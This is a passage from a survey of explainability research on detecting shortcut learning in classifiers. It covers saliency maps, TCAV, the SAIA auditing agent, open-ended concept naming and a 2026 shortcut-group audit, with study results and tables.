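Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods produced noticeably different maps. A better reason to accept their conclusion is that these pictures contain no tag to highlight, as in the sheep-and-cow example.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

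| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Relying network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relying network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV ranking | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were given both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the network that relied on the shortcut. Among people who were not warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated it a point lower than the normal network, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations seem to have made people a little more cautious, but a rating of 3 is not low enough to keep a faulty classifier out of use.

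TCAV can only rank concepts that someone has supplied. Similarly, an explanation built from a fixed list of bird parts cannot show that a classifier relies on a bird feeder, because the feeder is not on the list. Supplied concepts can also mislead, because *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the internal directions meant to represent a concept often rely heavily on features that merely occur alongside it.

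### Open-ended naming

A method that proposes its own names could in principle name a watermark that no user had suggested. OCCAM is such a method, but Russo and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs, which have no planted shortcuts.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. Its agent, SAIA, is a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no fixed list of attributes. SAIA proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, then generates or edits pictures to check. Once it reaches a conclusion, it makes new pictures with and without the attribute, and starts another round if the classifier's scores for the two sets are not clearly different.

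The researchers built 130 artificial classifiers with known preferences. Each combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score unless a chosen attribute was present. One, for example, gave birds a full score only when they were on a beach. GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions with those of other methods and judged SAIA's closer to the truth about 60% of the time when the classifier's preference was strong. This is a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance, and the comparison does not measure how often SAIA was right.

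Ten further classifiers each relied on two attributes. Five responded fully only when both were present (for example, a wooden bench on a beach), and SAIA found both attributes in 80% of these cases. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases. The researchers think it stopped looking after finding one. These harder cases are another example of overdetermination, and a classifier that predicts "hummingbird" from either a bird or a feeder would be one of them.

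SAIA also did worse when the planted preference was unusual, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. The researchers suspect that the language model's prior associations limited which hypotheses it tested. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would probably do better. But the benchmark only includes attributes that a text-guided or demographic model could recognise, so it doesn't test whether SAIA can find shortcuts that have no name.

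A similar test on sound gave encouraging results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly named three of the four but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut.

Open-ended naming has also revealed a real shortcut in pictures. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a concept generator that produced names such as "orange circular marker" for skin photographs, without being given information about the coloured patches that often accompany harmless lesions. Adding a patch to correctly labelled pictures of malignant lesions made the classifier mislabel 74.9% of them. This fell to 59.9% after the researchers removed training pictures with patch-like concepts and retrained the final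 classifier. They chose which concepts to filter using labels that showed which pictures had patches, so the generator supplied the names but did not identify the suspicious ones by itself.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate that decision. It flags internal features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased pictures. The published examples are "freight car" and "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found that graffiti was a shortcut for the first and feeders for the second.

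These studies partly answer the objection from Adebayo and colleagues, because software can name some cues that nobody asked about. None of them hides a shortcut in an ImageNet or CIFAR-10 classifier and checks whether removing openly named parts reveals it to someone who doesn't know it is there, though that experiment would be fairly easy to run.

### The conflict over overlap with the object

Researchers often give higher scores to explanations that lie inside the labelled object, so a method that reveals a shortcut may score poorly. Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and outputs "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder. A correct explanation would mark the feeder and get a low score, while an incorrect one that outlined the bird would get a perfect score. This measure assumes that the classifier uses the object, which is what researchers are using the explanation to check.

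Carter and colleagues warn against this kind of bias. They accept that their pixel subsets look uninterpretable, but prefer reporting the features a network uses to steering explanations towards what people expect to see. Chockler and colleagues agree in principle that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if it is not intuitive. But they also consider it an advantage of ReX that its explanations overlap less with "irrelevant parts of the image", by which they mean the background or an added patch.

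These two positions conflict whenever a classifier uses the background. The tennis player's shorts are enough for ResNet50 to output "racket", so they are a correct explanation by Chockler and colleagues' definition, but they would count as an error in a test of overlap with the racket. Russo and colleagues similarly present OCCAM's overlap with objects as a strength.

The Photobombing pictures are a fairer test because Chockler and colleagues added random patches that the networks could not have learned as cues for the class. A network might still respond to a patch, but there is less reason to expect it to.

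Overlap with a planted shortcut is a better measure than overlap with the object, provided the network relies on the shortcut. Even then, a high score can be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the hospital tag, both for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relying | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relying | Dogs, normal |
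|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation matched the tag best when the network relied on it, but it also highlighted the tag most when the network did not. On the dog photographs, all four methods scored nearly the same for networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not, so their maps were little help in telling whether the tag mattered. Tests with planted shortcuts therefore need to include networks that ignore the cue as well as networks that use it.

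### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, an audit from August 2026, looks for recurring patterns instead. It covers faces, chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin lesions and Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but not ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

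The researchers train three networks for each dataset. The first is the one under audit, trained on pictures in which the cue and the label usually go together. The second learns the same task from roughly balanced pictures. The third learns to predict the cue itself, such as the background. They divide each picture into a grid and rank the cells by saliency for each network, giving rankings u, w and v respectively. The shortcut score for a picture is a correlation:

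ρ = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

Here û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. A high score means that the cells that matter in the audited network and the cue network match more closely than expected from the balanced network. The researchers then sort the pictures' maps into eight recurring patterns, which can have very different error rates. In one pattern for faces, the network mislabelled nine of the ten most typical pictures.

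To check the maps, the researchers masked an eighth of each picture. For a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, masking the cells most associated with the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random cells. Masking the cells most associated with the shortcut raised accuracy by 1.3 points. It did not narrow the gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background, perhaps because most of the background was still visible.

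Changing the network's internal features worked better. The researchers weakened features in the shortcut cells and strengthened those in the task cells, without retraining. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, this narrowed the 41.6-point gap by 9.7 points and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Four more rounds of weakening shortcut features brought the total reduction in the gap to 17.7 points.

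Weakening the shortcut features alone did not reliably help with tissue slides or skin lesions. The shortcut there was the source of the image, which can affect staining, colour and resolution throughout. Like the texture and frequency shortcuts in ImageNet, such shortcuts are hard to isolate by region.

The maps are also weaker evidence of causes than the interventions. A cell can count towards the shortcut because both networks rank it unusually low, and the researchers warn against treating the maps as ground truth. The audit can't start without a suspected cue, because the third network has to learn to predict it. When nobody suspects a particular cue, the researchers suggest first using software that finds groups of pictures with many errors, then testing possible cues one at a time.
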